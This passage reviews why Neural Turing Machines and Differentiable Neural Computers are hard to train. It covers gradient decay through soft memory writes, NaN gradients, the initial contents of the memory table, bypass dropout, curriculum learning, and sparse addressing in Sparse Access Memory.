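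Under the theorem that follows from this analysis, the gradient from $t_1$ to $t_0$ does not vanish in the ideal case where the table has as many slots as the sequence has steps, each hidden state occupies its own slot, the prediction at $t_1$ depends on nothing before $t_0$, and the read is perfect. Because the theorem assumes the skill that training is supposed to produce, it explains why a trained memory can keep improving over long gaps, but not how an untrained one starts to improve.

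Gulcehre and colleagues analyzed untrained networks by assuming that the heads choose slots at random. In a table of $k$ slots, the average chain of wormholes ending in a slot after $T$ steps then has about $T/k - 1$ links, which is 3 for 200 steps and 50 slots. They also simulated a dependency from step 50 back to step 5, with 200 runs for each table size. The shortest path between those steps became much shorter as the table grew, even with random reads, and fixed writing rules made better use of small tables than random writing did. A gradient can pass through a short path that exists by chance, but the network still has to learn to use that path.

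### Do wormholes survive soft heads?

Gulcehre and colleagues say that their result applies only when every head picks exactly one slot, a condition that neither the NTM nor the DNC meets. Such hard heads give the content path factors of exactly 1, but they leave the addresses without a gradient, so training has to use an approximate one.

With soft heads, a read connects to every earlier write, and the content formula gives the strength of each connection. In the example above, with weights of 0.9 at the write and the read and 200 stray writes of 0.01, the connection had a strength of 0.11. A recurrent path that scales the gradient by 0.9 per step would leave $0.9^{200}$, less than one part in a billion. But the connection weakens exponentially with the number of stray writes, so soft writing brings back the kind of decay that the wormhole was meant to remove. Keeping half of the gradient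 requires the product of stray write weight and erase value to stay below about 0.0035 over 200 steps and 0.0007 over 1,000.

An untrained head can't meet those limits. If it spreads its writes evenly over 128 slots with an erase value of 1, the table keeps 0.21 of the gradient after 200 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. Gulcehre and colleagues also warn that diffuse writes early in training overwrite much of the memory at each step.

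Soft reads damage gradients less than soft writes do. *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (Kerg, Kanuparthi et al., 2020) studies a recurrent network that keeps all its past states and reads them by soft attention. If the network attends equally to every past state, the gradient norm falls no faster than $1/T$ for a sequence of length $T$, whatever function computes the attention scores. Over 1,000 steps, $1/T$ is 0.001, whereas a recurrent factor of 0.9 at each step would leave about $10^{-46}$.

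Kerg and colleagues get a stronger bound if the network attends to at most $\kappa$ past states at a time. The gradient norm then stays above a constant times $1/\kappa^d$, where $d$ is the number of hops in the longest chain of reads that the task needs. With $\kappa = 10$ and $d = 3$, $1/\kappa^d$ is 0.001 for any sequence length. Adding a hop lowers the bound more than attending to a few more states does, because $d$ is in the exponent.

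These bounds extend the wormhole result to soft reads, but not to a table that the network rewrites. Storing every state sets all the erase factors to 1, but the memory then grows with the sequence. An NTM or DNC has a fixed number of slots, and every write can damage what they hold.

Writing to memory less often may help gradients reach earlier inputs. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) measures how well a network remembers an input by the norm of the gradient of its present state with respect to that input. In a recurrent network this contribution shrinks by some factor $\lambda$ per step. A write saves the controller's state before it decays further, so a memory with $D$ slots cuts the sequence into $D+1$ stretches, and the decay starts afresh in each. The paper proves that equal stretches maximise its lower bound on the average contribution.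 For $\lambda = 0.9$ and a sequence of 50 steps, the average is, up to a constant, 0.20 without a memory and 0.65 with four evenly spaced writes.

They tested this rule on copying with only four slots, so that the controller had to compress several inputs into each write.

| Writing rule for the DNC | Accuracy, 50 steps | Accuracy, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| at random steps | 47.6% | 37.0% |
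| evenly spaced | 97.7% | 69.3% |

Writing at random intervals did worse than writing at every step, so fewer writes alone don't explain the gain. The theory also assumes all inputs are equally important and leaves out the addresses. On tasks where some inputs matter more, Le and colleagues got better results by keeping recent controller states in a small cache and letting the network choose among them at each write.

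### Holding the factor near one

Hung Le returned to the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent may receive a reward hundreds of steps after the observation that earned it. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, write many memory updates in a common form:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \odot C_t + U_t$$

The calibration matrix $C_t$ scales each stored number separately, and $U_t$ adds new content. For an NTM, each entry of $C_t$ is $1 - w_t(i)\,e_t(j)$, so the analysis concerns the same product of factors as above. If $C_t$ is a fixed matrix, an entry below 1 makes the gradient vanish and an entry above 1 makes it explode. In the experiments, the product for a fixed, learned matrix vanished within ten steps.

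Their replacement lets each factor range from 0 to 2, so the network can strengthen a memory as well as weaken it:

$$C_t = 1 + \tanh(\theta_t \otimes v_c(x_t))$$

Here $v_c$ is a linear function of the input and $\theta_t$ is a row that the model draws at random from 128 learned rows. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the tanh averages to 0 and each factor averages to 1. If the factors at different steps are also independent, the product averages to 1 for any number of steps. Consecutive observations in reinforcement learning are rarely independent, so the model chooses rows at random to reduce the correlation.

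Even when the factors average 1, a typical product can be far from 1. Suppose each factor is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The product averages 1 over any number of steps, but a run of 100 steps with 50 of each gives $0.75^{50}$, less than one millionth. Rare runs with enormous products bring the average up to 1. Le and colleagues found that their products drifted away from 1, though more slowly than those of the other learned designs, and that a few grew large enough to need gradient clipping.

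The method still worked over long gaps. In one test, an agent sees a colour code, spends 500 steps picking apples and then must choose the door of the same colour. The new memory solved it perfectly, while the next best model succeeded 25% of the time. The comparison included a GRU and a transformer but no NTM or DNC.

Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Phasor Memory Networks*, set the factor to exactly 1. Their slots store angles, and a write adds to the angle:

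$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + \Delta M_t) \bmod 2\pi$$

The derivative of the new angle with respect to the old one stays 1 after any number of writes, and the stored angle stays bounded because it wraps around. The derivative is guaranteed to be 1 only along this direct path. The weights that decide which slot to update also depend on the stored angles, and the size of the gradient through those weights is not constrained.

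Keeping every factor at 1 creates another way for gradients to explode. When many steps write to the same slot, the error at a later read passes undiminished to all of them, and their contributions add up. Goo and colleagues divide the gradient of each update by $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of tokens that write to the same group of slots, and leave the update itself unchanged. If the $s$ gradients are independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt{s}$ and the division cancels the growth. For 100 independent writes, the sum is 10 times as large as one gradient, and the rule reduces it to the size of one gradient. If all 100 gradients point in the same direction, the sum is 100 times as large as one gradient, and the rule reduces it only to 10 times.

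The network was tested on copying random sequences of up to 1,024 bytes. It has 30 million parameters, 85 slots, and ordinary attention layers that together can look back at most 1,536 bytes. Copying $N$ bytes requires looking back about $2N$, so attention alone should fail beyond 768 bytes. Without slots, accuracy was close to 100% up to 768 bytes and 0% at 1,152, while the version with slots stayed near 100% at 1,024.

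The gradient norm in that run spiked to as high as about 18 when the network began to use its slots, but training still converged. This fits the account of the write-read circle, in which the attention layers learn first and the table contributes little until something forces its use. In a separate test on 0.5 billion tokens of text, a version without slots did about as well as the full model. Goo and colleagues credit the convergence to their two stabilising measures. But on the copying task they compared their model with a network that had no slots, so the result doesn't show whether a slot memory without the angles or the division by $\sqrt{s}$ would have diverged.

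### Do shared slots cancel their own gradients?

*Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, 2026) studies a memory for a language model that also processes images. The memory is a matrix of 64 slots that every image shares, and a decoder has to reconstruct faces from it. The paper concludes that the gradient on such a matrix shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of images, not of slots, and says this explains why the NTM and the DNC never scaled to realistic data.

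Their theorem assumes that the gradients $g_i$ from different images are independent, have variance $\sigma^2$ and average to zero. It then states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g\| = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

The proof shows only that the left side is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The bigger problem is that it assumes the average gradient over the training data is zero. Training follows that average, so if it is zero, gradient descent should leave the matrix unchanged, and the theorem describes only the remaining noise. If the average is not zero, it doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. With an average gradient of size 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise over 99,000 images falls to 0.0016 while the average stays at 0.05. All of a network's weights are shared across training examples, just as this matrix is, and backpropagation trains them.

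Yu and colleagues also estimate that updates of about $10^{-10}$ per step were too small to move the slots. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient doesn't by itself cause a small update.

They support the theorem with a series of failed designs. The first three were:

- A memory that the language model's hidden states wrote to by attention. The attention collapsed almost completely onto a single slot.
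- A memory with two writers, one for visual data and one for the hidden states, and extra losses to keep the slots diverse and stable. Those losses fell to zero without affecting what the slots held.
- A memory in which each slot covered a fixed patch of the image. After 30 passes over 99,000 images, the gate that mixed the two sources was still at its starting value of 0.5.

A fourth design shortened the path between the error and the memory to two layers, but all five versions of it also failed. A later experiment offers a simpler explanation. A decoder reconstructed clear faces from the visual data before it entered the language model, but the same kind of decoder produced pure noise from the model's hidden states. Yu and colleagues concluded that their memory had been learning from a signal with no recoverable visual information and that the earlier experiments were "doomed from the source".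 These failures therefore can't confirm a theorem about cancelling gradients.

The successful design updates each slot with a running average of the image data that best matches it, without backpropagating into the memory. It also reads the visual data before the language model processes it, so the success could come from the better input, the new learning rule or both.

The NTM and the DNC fill their memory tables afresh for each sequence instead of learning the contents as weights. The gradient that reaches a slot comes only from that sequence and passes on to the controller's weights. Gradients from different sequences therefore never conflict over a slot's contents, except in versions that learn the table's initial contents.

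## Training failures in practice and the remedies tried

Researchers who train NTMs and DNCs keep running into the same problems. Gradients become NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0 divided by 0), and a single update with such a gradient destroys the network's weights. The loss stays high for a whole run, or it falls and later jumps back up. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with one solving the task and the other failing.

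### What failing runs look like

In *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) trained each of their models at least five times on copying and on associative recall, with tables of 128 slots of width 20. The original NTM rarely converged on associative recall. On copying, it learned slowly with one read head and one write head. With two of each it learned faster, but its loss kept spiking after it had settled near zero. They also report that training usually converged with small tables and struggled with large ones, though they don't give the sizes. This fits the gradient formulas, since an evenly spread write followed by an evenly spread read passes back only $1/N$ of the gradient in a table of $N$ slots.

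For each model, Zhang and colleagues show the learning curve they saw most often, so their results don't show how often training failed. They report that the runs that converged all took similar numbers of iterations, so the random starting weights seem to affect whether a run succeeds more than how long it takes.

A slip of the head is a likelier cause of the loss spikes than overfitting, which is the paper's explanation. The network trained on new random sequences at every iteration, so it had little to memorise. One slip displaces every later vector and gives even a nearly perfect network a very high loss on that sequence.

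DNC training also depends on the random seed. Franke and colleagues trained DNCs with identical settings on individual bAbI tasks and found that only the starting weights determined which runs converged. In the 20 joint training runs of Graves and colleagues, the mean error on the simplest bAbI task, which requires finding a single fact, was 9.0% with a spread of 12.6 points. Since error can't be negative, a spread larger than the mean suggests a few very bad runs among many good ones. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) reports that only 2 of 6 DNC runs reached a good loss when storing and retrieving images of handwritten characters, even with the best settings from a grid search. The paper's own memory, whose reading and writing rules contain no trained parameters, was much easier to train.

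The accuracy of recurrent networks without memory slots also varies across training seeds. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained a recurrent network to keep a running sum modulo 5 over sequences of up to 40 symbols. At length 80, its accuracy over seven seeds averaged 69%, with a spread of 22 points. When the network could also attend to its own recent memory updates, the average hardly changed but the spread fell to 8 points.

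Training can also converge on a procedure with a hidden fault. Aleš trained one NTM that copied long sequences almost perfectly, and another on repeat copy with up to 10 vectors and up to 10 repetitions. The second made mistakes on 104 of 10,000 test inputs with 20 vectors and 20 repetitions, but on 4,418 when the inputs had 10 vectors and 20 repetitions. The shorter inputs need fewer slots and fewer steps, so neither a lack of memory nor the number of steps explains the failure.

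### Gradients that become NaN

The 2014 NTM paper came without code, so other people wrote their own versions. Collier and Beel reviewed seven of these open-source implementations. In three, gradients reportedly sometimes became NaN and ended training. Others reportedly converged slowly or came with no figures for learning speed. The three with NaN gradients initialized memory differently, one with random numbers, one with a small constant and one with learned values, so the starting contents are unlikely to explain the NaNs.

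The NTM's formulas can divide by zero in the sharpening step, and in the cosine similarity if a slot contains only zeros. Gulcehre and colleagues, who start each sequence with empty slots, add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator of the cosine.

Gradient clipping is the usual precaution against gradients that are too large. Graves and colleagues clipped each gradient with respect to the LSTM controller's activations to the range from −10 to 10. Collier and Beel rescaled the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeded 50. *Neural Random-Access Machines* (2015), which describes another external-memory network, uses the same kind of rescaling because the network becomes very deep when unrolled. Clipping can prevent NaNs caused by exploding gradients, but it can't repair an existing NaN, because rescaling a NaN gives another NaN. It also doesn't help when gradients are too small.

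Collier and Beel also clipped the controller's outputs to the range from −20 to 20. If this limit applies to the number that sets the sharpening exponent, the exponent can't exceed 21. Weights spread equally over 128 slots round to zero when raised to the power of 22, but not 21. They don't give this as their reason for clipping, but their networks trained without NaNs.

### What the table holds at the start

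Before an NTM reads its first input, something has to be in the table. Of the seven implementations, five started with random numbers, one with a small constant and one with values learned by backpropagation. Collier and Beel compared these three choices:

- Constant: every entry starts at $10^{-6}$.
- Learned: training adjusts the starting value of every entry, which adds $N \times W$ parameters, or 2,560 for their table.
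- Random: each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, with extreme values cut off.

They trained an NTM with 128 slots of width 20, one read head, one write head and an LSTM controller of 100 units. They ran each version ten times on each of three tasks and compared the median learning curves. The table shows how many times faster the constant start reached near-zero error.

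| Task | Compared with learned start | Compared with random start |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 | random start did not solve the task in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Associative recall | 1.15 | 5.3 |

Collier and Beel report that starting the memory at a constant value made training converge twice as fast, on average, as the next best choice. Most of that average comes from the copy task. On the other two tasks, the constant start was 1.35 and 1.15 times as fast as the next best choice.

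The starting contents of memory matter because content lookup compares the key with every slot, including those the network has never written to. Suppose a key perfectly matches one stored vector in a table of 128 slots, and the other 127 slots still hold random vectors of width 20. Their similarities to the key average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, and the largest is usually about 0.5. At a key strength of 5, the matching slot gets a weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.54 if all the unused slots had a similarity of 0. If the network draws new random contents for every sequence, the controller can't learn keys that are dissimilar to them. With a constant start, all unused slots point in the same direction, so the controller can learn keys at right angles to that direction.

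Random contents also interfere with writing. The stored values lie between −1 and 1, so random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5 are nearly as large as the data, and the network has to erase them before it can store anything cleanly. A slot filled with $10^{-6}$ is practically empty, so the first write stores its add vector almost unchanged even if the controller hasn't yet learned to use the erase vector.

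If all memory slots start out identical, a lookup can't tell them apart and the addresses get no gradient. Collier and Beel's network starts with identical slots but avoids this problem by learning each head's starting weighting, which takes only 256 parameters for two heads and 128 slots. A head can then begin at a particular slot and move on by shifts, so the first write makes one slot different from the rest. The modified NTM of Gulcehre and colleagues instead distinguishes slots by learned address vectors, and Zhang and colleagues initialised the slots in a way that suggests an order for reading and writing.

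With its memory initialized to a constant value, the NTM learned almost as fast as DeepMind's official DNC. It took 1.2 times as long on copying, 1.06 times as long on repeat copy, and the same time on associative recall. The NTM's reputation for instability therefore comes at least partly from its implementations. But these figures are medians of ten runs, and as many as four of the ten could have failed without changing the median much.

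### Controllers that work without the memory

A DNC's output adds two contributions, one from the controller and one from the vectors that the read heads fetched:

$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_\mu \mu_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the controller's output and $\mu_t$ holds the read vectors. Franke and colleagues call the direct connection from $h_t$ to $y_t$ the bypass. Early in training, the read vectors are mostly noise, while the bypass gives the controller an immediate error signal. Once an LSTM controller has reduced the loss through its own state, training does little to make the memory useful.

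To measure how much a trained DNC relied on its memory, Franke and colleagues computed its answers from $\mu_t$ alone and compared them with its normal answers. Networks that relied heavily on the memory performed well, while in networks that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the answer. This correlation does not show that using the memory improves performance, because a network could also come to rely on its memory after finding a good solution. A better test is to push the network to use its memory and see whether its performance improves.

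Their method for this, bypass dropout, sets a randomly chosen tenth of the controller's values on the bypass to zero at each training step:

$$y_t = W_h (h_t \odot m_t) + W_\mu \mu_t$$

Each entry of the dropout mask $m_t$ is randomly 0 or 1. The heads still receive the complete $h_t$, so dropout makes the controller's direct answers less reliable without disturbing its memory instructions. Dropout applies only during training.

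Franke and colleagues combined this with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector of activations to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. They applied it inside the controller and to the controller's output to the heads. This keeps the raw key strengths and gates from drifting to extreme values, where their gradients are small. Normalising the keys, gates and vectors separately worked no better than normalising them together. On the simplest bAbI task, normalisation cut the time to convergence by more than half, and dropout shortened it further.

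The table gives the results on all 20 bAbI tasks, with five runs per version. Every version uses content lookup alone, without temporal links.

| Version | Mean error | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| no remedy | 17.6% | 1.6 |
| layer normalisation | 13.6% | 3.3 |
| bypass dropout | 9.7% | 2.9 |
| both | 6.3% | 2.7 |
| both, with a second controller that reads backwards | 3.2% | 0.5 |

Bypass dropout helped more than normalisation, and using both helped most. Neither reduced the spread, which was already small once the links were removed and grew from 1.6 to 2.7 points with both remedies. Franke and colleagues claim that variation fell by up to 90%, comparing the last row with the original DNC's spread of 7.6. Much of that reduction comes from the backward controller, which gives the network information about the question while it is still reading the story and so makes it easier to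 select what to store.

Results on some tasks still depended on the random seed after both remedies. On path finding, the mean error was 43.3% with a spread of 36.7 points, though the best network reached 0.8%. Every run with the backward controller solved the task.

Bypass dropout may also work partly as ordinary dropout, which researchers use to prevent overfitting. Franke and colleagues noticed that some of the failed networks fitted the training stories without converging on a general solution, but they didn't test dropout on other connections for comparison. They report that the network with the remedy used its gates more sensibly, writing new information to unused slots, skipping words such as articles and prepositions, and relying on the memory most when it had to answer.

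In the modified NTM of Gulcehre and colleagues, the recurrent controller took a similar shortcut. It used the learned address vectors as an additional weight matrix and made no real use of the contents stored with them. The penalty that pulls the read head towards slots already written was one of two that they added against this. The other makes the controller predict the next input, so that it has to exploit the order of the sequence. At step $t$, the read penalty equals

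$$\left(1 - \bar w^w_t \cdot w^r_t\right)^2$$

where $\bar w^w_t$ is the average of all write weightings so far and $w^r_t$ is the current read weighting. Suppose the network has written to ten different slots. Reading one of them costs $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, while reading an unused slot costs 1, so the penalty does favour used slots. But the cost falls to 0 if the network puts all ten writes and the read on the same slot. The penalty therefore also rewards the network for using only one slot. Gulcehre and colleagues describe both penalties as effective in preliminary experiments but give no figures.

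### Writes that collapse, spread out or drift

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, encountered slot collapse, where most writes go to a few slots, in a memory for robots that learn tasks by imitating demonstrations. The robot sees a cue, such as which shelf a book came from, and needs it later, when the cue is out of sight. A summary of the robot's movements so far determines which slots it writes to. The paper also lists two other common training failures. One is diffuse writing, which spreads one observation over many slots, and the other is storing information in a form that later reads can't recover. Li and colleagues added a small loss term against each of the three failures.

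The balance loss measures how far the average write weighting is from an even spread over the $K$ slots:

$$L_{bal} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\bar\omega_j - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\omega_j$ is the average weight that slot $j$ receives over all write steps. The entropy loss is the average entropy of the individual write weightings, scaled so that an even spread gives 1 and a write to a single slot gives 0. With four slots, a network that always writes to slot 1 has an entropy loss of 0 and a balance loss of 0.19, while a network that spreads every write evenly has an entropy loss of 1 and a balance loss of 0. Both losses are zero only if the network puts each write on one slot and uses all four slots equally often.

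The consistency loss penalises the difference between what the network proposes to write and what it reads at the same step. This encourages the network to store information it can read back, but the loss is lowest when the network always reads its newest entry, and the robot's tasks require reading old ones. The loss must therefore be weighted weakly enough for the main objective to override it.

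Li and colleagues tested the robot on five tasks, with 25 trials each, and scored the share of task stages it completed. The full model averaged 69.2%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Without the three losses it averaged 66.1%, with a standard error of 2.8, a difference within the noise. Removing the movement-based choice of slots lowered the score much more, to 52.2%. In the full model, about 65% of the slots were the main target of at least one write, so the writes had not collapsed, but they don't report this figure for a model trained without the losses.

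*Neural Random-Access Machines*, by contrast, rewards high entropy in the controller's choices early in training and reduces the reward exponentially. Without this reward, the network might commit to one choice too soon and have little chance of moving to a better one. The gradient formulas also favour blurred weightings early in training.

Zhang and colleagues addressed a different problem, stored contents that drift away from what they should be. They tested three versions of the NTM with additional tables:

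- NTM1 has a hidden table that the controller can't write to. At each step this table becomes $a$ times its old contents plus $b$ times the contents of the ordinary table, and the read head reads only the hidden table.
- NTM2 has two tables, each with its own write head. The contents of the upper table also flow into the lower one, which the read head uses.
- NTM3 has a controller with several LSTM layers, each of which writes to its own table.

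In NTM1, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, a stray write that changes an entry by 0.5 changes the hidden entry by only 0.05 on that step. The smoothing also slows correct writes, so a newly stored vector takes several steps to appear at full strength.

On copying, NTM1 and NTM2 converged faster than the original NTM and had fewer loss spikes. On associative recall, they converged more often. NTM2 needed about 37,000 iterations, while NTM1 needed about 50,000, as did the original when it converged. NTM3 had a loss spike roughly every 1,000 iterations on copying and often failed on associative recall. Zhang and colleagues gave every table in these models 128 slots, so NTM1 and NTM2 had twice the storage of the original, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of size. Aleš later trained an NTM with a single table to copy almost perfectly, so copying at least doesn't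 require a second table.

### Starting with easier examples

Curriculum learning trains a network on easy examples first and makes them harder as it improves. Graves and colleagues found it essential for every DNC experiment except bAbI, though they don't report results without it. bAbI may be an exception because its training already mixes easy and hard tasks at random.

For each task they wrote a sequence of lessons, each of which raised at least one measure of difficulty. When the DNC learned to follow paths through a graph, these measures were the number of nodes, the number of connections leaving each node and the length of the path. After a fixed number of updates, they tested the network and moved it to the next lesson if it passed a threshold:

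| Task | Condition for the next lesson |
|---|---|
| Following a path; inferring family relations | 90% of test problems solved |
| Finding a shortest path | 80% of paths at most one step too long |
| Moving blocks to satisfy a list of goals | 85% of the relevant constraints satisfied |

On some tasks, training only on the current lesson made the network worse at earlier ones. Graves and colleagues therefore drew 10% of the examples from earlier lessons for path following, inference and the block puzzle. The shortest-path lessons didn't need this because each one already included the easier problems.

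Short problems probably help because few stray writes come between storing a vector and reading it, so the gradient is still strong. Longer problems then repeat the same operations more times. However, an LSTM controller can solve short problems in its own state, so the external memory becomes necessary only when the problems exceed what the controller can hold.

Other memory models also need a curriculum. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, trained a network that moves over a memory tape in discrete steps, and without a curriculum it could solve its tasks only for the shortest sequences. *Neural Random-Access Machines* calls curriculum learning crucial for very complicated problems. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, found that plain LSTM networks, which have no external memory, also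 failed at repeat copy when trained directly on the hardest version. They replaced hand-chosen thresholds, which are hard to tune, with an algorithm that picks the next task according to how fast the network is improving. In some cases this halved the training time of their LSTM networks.

### Parameter searches and second tests

Researchers also looked for hyperparameter settings that fail less often. Graves and colleagues chose the DNC's settings by large grid searches, then trained 20 networks with each chosen setting. On bAbI, the DNC setting with the lowest average error was not the one that produced the best single network, while for the LSTM and the NTM the same setting did both. A search can raise the share of runs that succeed, but the DNC runs in *The Kanerva Machine* already used the best settings from such a search, and four of the six still fell short.

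The table sorts the remedies by the cause they address. Several groups use gradient clipping, but none of the works discussed here compares training with and without it. Gulcehre and colleagues also reported clear gains from layer normalisation, but they used it together with dropout, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Csordás and Schmidhuber instead use masks and sharpened links to address errors in lookup and link-following.

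| Cause | Remedy | Tested by | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding gradients | clipping | no direct comparison | widely used |
| Starting contents that disturb lookup | small constant values | Collier and Beel | none known |
| Controller answers without the memory | bypass dropout | Franke and colleagues | none known |
| Badly scaled controller outputs | layer normalisation | Franke and colleagues | Gulcehre and colleagues, combined with dropout |
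| Drifting contents | additional tables | Zhang and colleagues | none known |
| Slot collapse and diffuse writing | balance and entropy losses | Li and colleagues | none known |
| Long problems that give no useful gradient at first | curriculum | Graves and colleagues | Zaremba and Sutskever, with a discrete tape |

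## Sparse and discrete addressing

Every soft read or write in an NTM or a DNC involves all the slots, so the computation per step grows with the size of the memory, even though a trained head usually puts nearly all its weight on a few slots. Sparse addressing restricts each head to a few slots per step, and discrete addressing restricts it to one. Both make large memories practical, but they remove part of the gradient that trains the controller to choose slots.

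### What soft access costs

A table of 100,000 slots of width 32 holds 3.2 million numbers, or 12.8 MB at four bytes each. The gradient for a weighting depends on what the slots held when the head used it, so backpropagation through time needs the table's contents at every step. Storing a copy for each of 1,000 steps takes 12.8 GB per sequence, or 102 GB for a batch of eight.

Actual programs use more memory than this. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) reports 29 GiB (31 GB) for an NTM with 64,000 slots of width 32 over 100 steps. Copies of the table alone would take 0.8 GB. The rest is probably intermediate results, which backpropagation keeps for each of the four heads. If memory use grows in proportion to both steps and slots, 1,000 steps with 100,000 slots would take nearly 490 GB.

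The DNC's link matrix is larger still because it has an entry for every pair of slots. With 100,000 slots it has 10 billion entries, which take 40 GB for one step and 40 TB for 1,000 steps.

### Reading and writing a few slots

Rae and colleagues built Sparse Access Memory (SAM), a relative of the NTM whose heads touch only a few slots per step. A read keeps the $K$ largest weights of a content lookup and sets the others to zero:

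$$r_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_t(s_i)\,M_t(s_i)$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the selected slots. The learning experiments used $K = 4$, and values of 8 and 16 made no significant difference.

Comparing the key with every slot to find the $K$ best would still take time proportional to $N$. SAM avoids this with an approximate nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds stored vectors close to the key without examining them all. For narrow slots, Rae and colleagues used k-d trees, which repeatedly split the slots by the value of one coordinate, so a search follows only a few branches. For wide slots they used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to land in the same one. The search time grows with $\log N$, but the search occasionally misses a close match. SAM updates the index after every write and rebuilds it after every $N$ insertions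 to keep it balanced. No gradient passes through the index, which only selects the slots.

Each write goes to the slots that the head has just read, to the least recently used slot, or to a mixture of both:

$$w^w_t = \alpha_t\left(\gamma_t\,w^r_{t-1} + (1-\gamma_t)\,I_t\right)$$

$I_t$ is 1 for the least recently used slot and 0 for the others, $\alpha_t$ is a write gate, and $\gamma_t$ sets how the write is split between the slots just read and the least recently used slot. SAM adds to the slots it has just read and clears the least recently used slot before writing there, so a write changes at most $K+1$ slots. Rae and colleagues considered choosing the write location by content, but a key has nothing to match in an empty table. A circular list keeps the slots in order of last use, so finding the least recently used one takes the same time for any table size.

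This rule replaces the DNC's usage vector, free gates and sort, but the controller can protect a slot only by reading it. If the network stores a vector and doesn't read it, it will overwrite that vector once every other slot has been used more recently. This would be a serious problem with 50 slots, but it can't happen within a few thousand steps with two million.

The rule also protects stored vectors from stray writes. SAM erases only the slot it is about to reuse, so the factor that scales the gradient through a stored vector stays at exactly 1 until its slot is reused. In the earlier soft-writing example, 13% of the gradient remained after 200 stray writes.

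### Undoing writes during the backward pass

Because each step changes so little of the table, SAM doesn't need to copy it. During the forward pass, SAM updates the table in place and records only the changes. The backward pass starts from the final table and undoes the changes one step at a time, so the correct contents are available when it computes the gradient for each step.

For one head with $K = 4$ and slots of width 32, a write affects at most five slots, or 160 numbers. Recording these numbers for 1,000 steps takes 0.64 MB, plus 12.8 MB for a single copy of the table. Copying the whole table at every step would take 12.8 GB.

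### How large the savings were

Rae and colleagues report a 1,000-fold speed-up and a 3,000-fold reduction in memory. Their test networks had an LSTM controller of 100 units, four heads and slots of width 32, and ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Xeon processor and 32 GiB of memory. With a million slots, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds for the NTM and 7 milliseconds for SAM, about 1,600 times less. Even when SAM compared the key with every slot instead of using the index, it was more than 100 times faster than the NTM. The advantage could be much smaller on the graphics processors that most researchers now use, because they do dense arithmetic in parallel.

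The memory figure comes from runs with 64,000 slots and 100 steps, in which the NTM used 29 GiB and SAM used 7.8 MiB, about 3,700 times less. SAM's figure excludes the 53 MiB it needs once to set up the network and its table. Including that memory lowers the ratio to about 490, but the ratio rises with sequence length because the set-up memory stays the same.

### Learning with sparse access

Rae and colleagues tested whether sparsity harms learning by comparing SAM with the NTM and with Dense Access Memory (DAM), a dense version of SAM. They trained each model from 30 random seeds on three tasks: copying up to 20 vectors, associative recall with 3 to 6 pairs, and sorting 20 items by priority. They used the learning rate that worked best for DAM, which if anything put SAM at a disadvantage. SAM learned copying about as fast as the dense models and reached its final error significantly faster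 on the other two tasks. The comparison with DAM is more informative because both models write to recently read or little-used slots.

They then made the tasks longer, doubling the maximum length whenever the training loss stayed below a threshold. Each dense model had 64 slots and each SAM had two million, so that all used roughly the same amount of physical memory over 100 steps. SAM reached greater lengths on all three tasks, and on associative recall it passed 4,000 steps, with gradients flowing back through the whole sequence. Because a dense model with 64 slots can't store thousands of items, this experiment shows what each model can do within a fixed memory budget but doesn't establish which kind of addressing learns better.

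After training on associative recall with sequences of length up to 10,000, SAM did much better than chance, though not perfectly, in tests at length 200,000. Sequences of that length are practical only with sparse access.

### What a slot outside the selection can teach

A slot that the head doesn't select contributes nothing to the read, so it gets no gradient. Suppose $K$ is 4 and the vector the network needs ranks fifth. Training can lower the scores of the four selected slots if they hold the wrong vectors, but no gradient from the fifth slot moves the key towards it, so the key reaches that slot only if the other changes happen to move it there. A soft read would give the fifth slot a small weight and therefore a small gradient, although a sharp softmax makes that gradient almost zero too. Rae and colleagues note that in a large table, only a negligible fraction of the slots gets any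 gradient from a sparse read.

In SAM, an unused slot eventually becomes the least recently used one and receives the next new vector, regardless of the keys. Unused slots are a worse problem in memories whose slots are trained weights, because a key that the network never selects gets no gradient and so never improves enough to be selected. *CNN with large memory layers* (2021) attached such a memory to an image classifier and found that the set of keys in use kept shrinking during training until it was a small fraction of the whole. The paper calls the unselected keys "dying keys".

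Researchers have tried different remedies:

- *Hierarchical Memory Networks* (2016) describes a model that reads only the top $K$ stored facts, with an extra training signal that pushes the right fact into that set. This requires labels for the relevant facts, as the first Memory Networks did.
- *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) adds a loss that rewards even use of the slots across a stretch of text but lets each single lookup stay concentrated.
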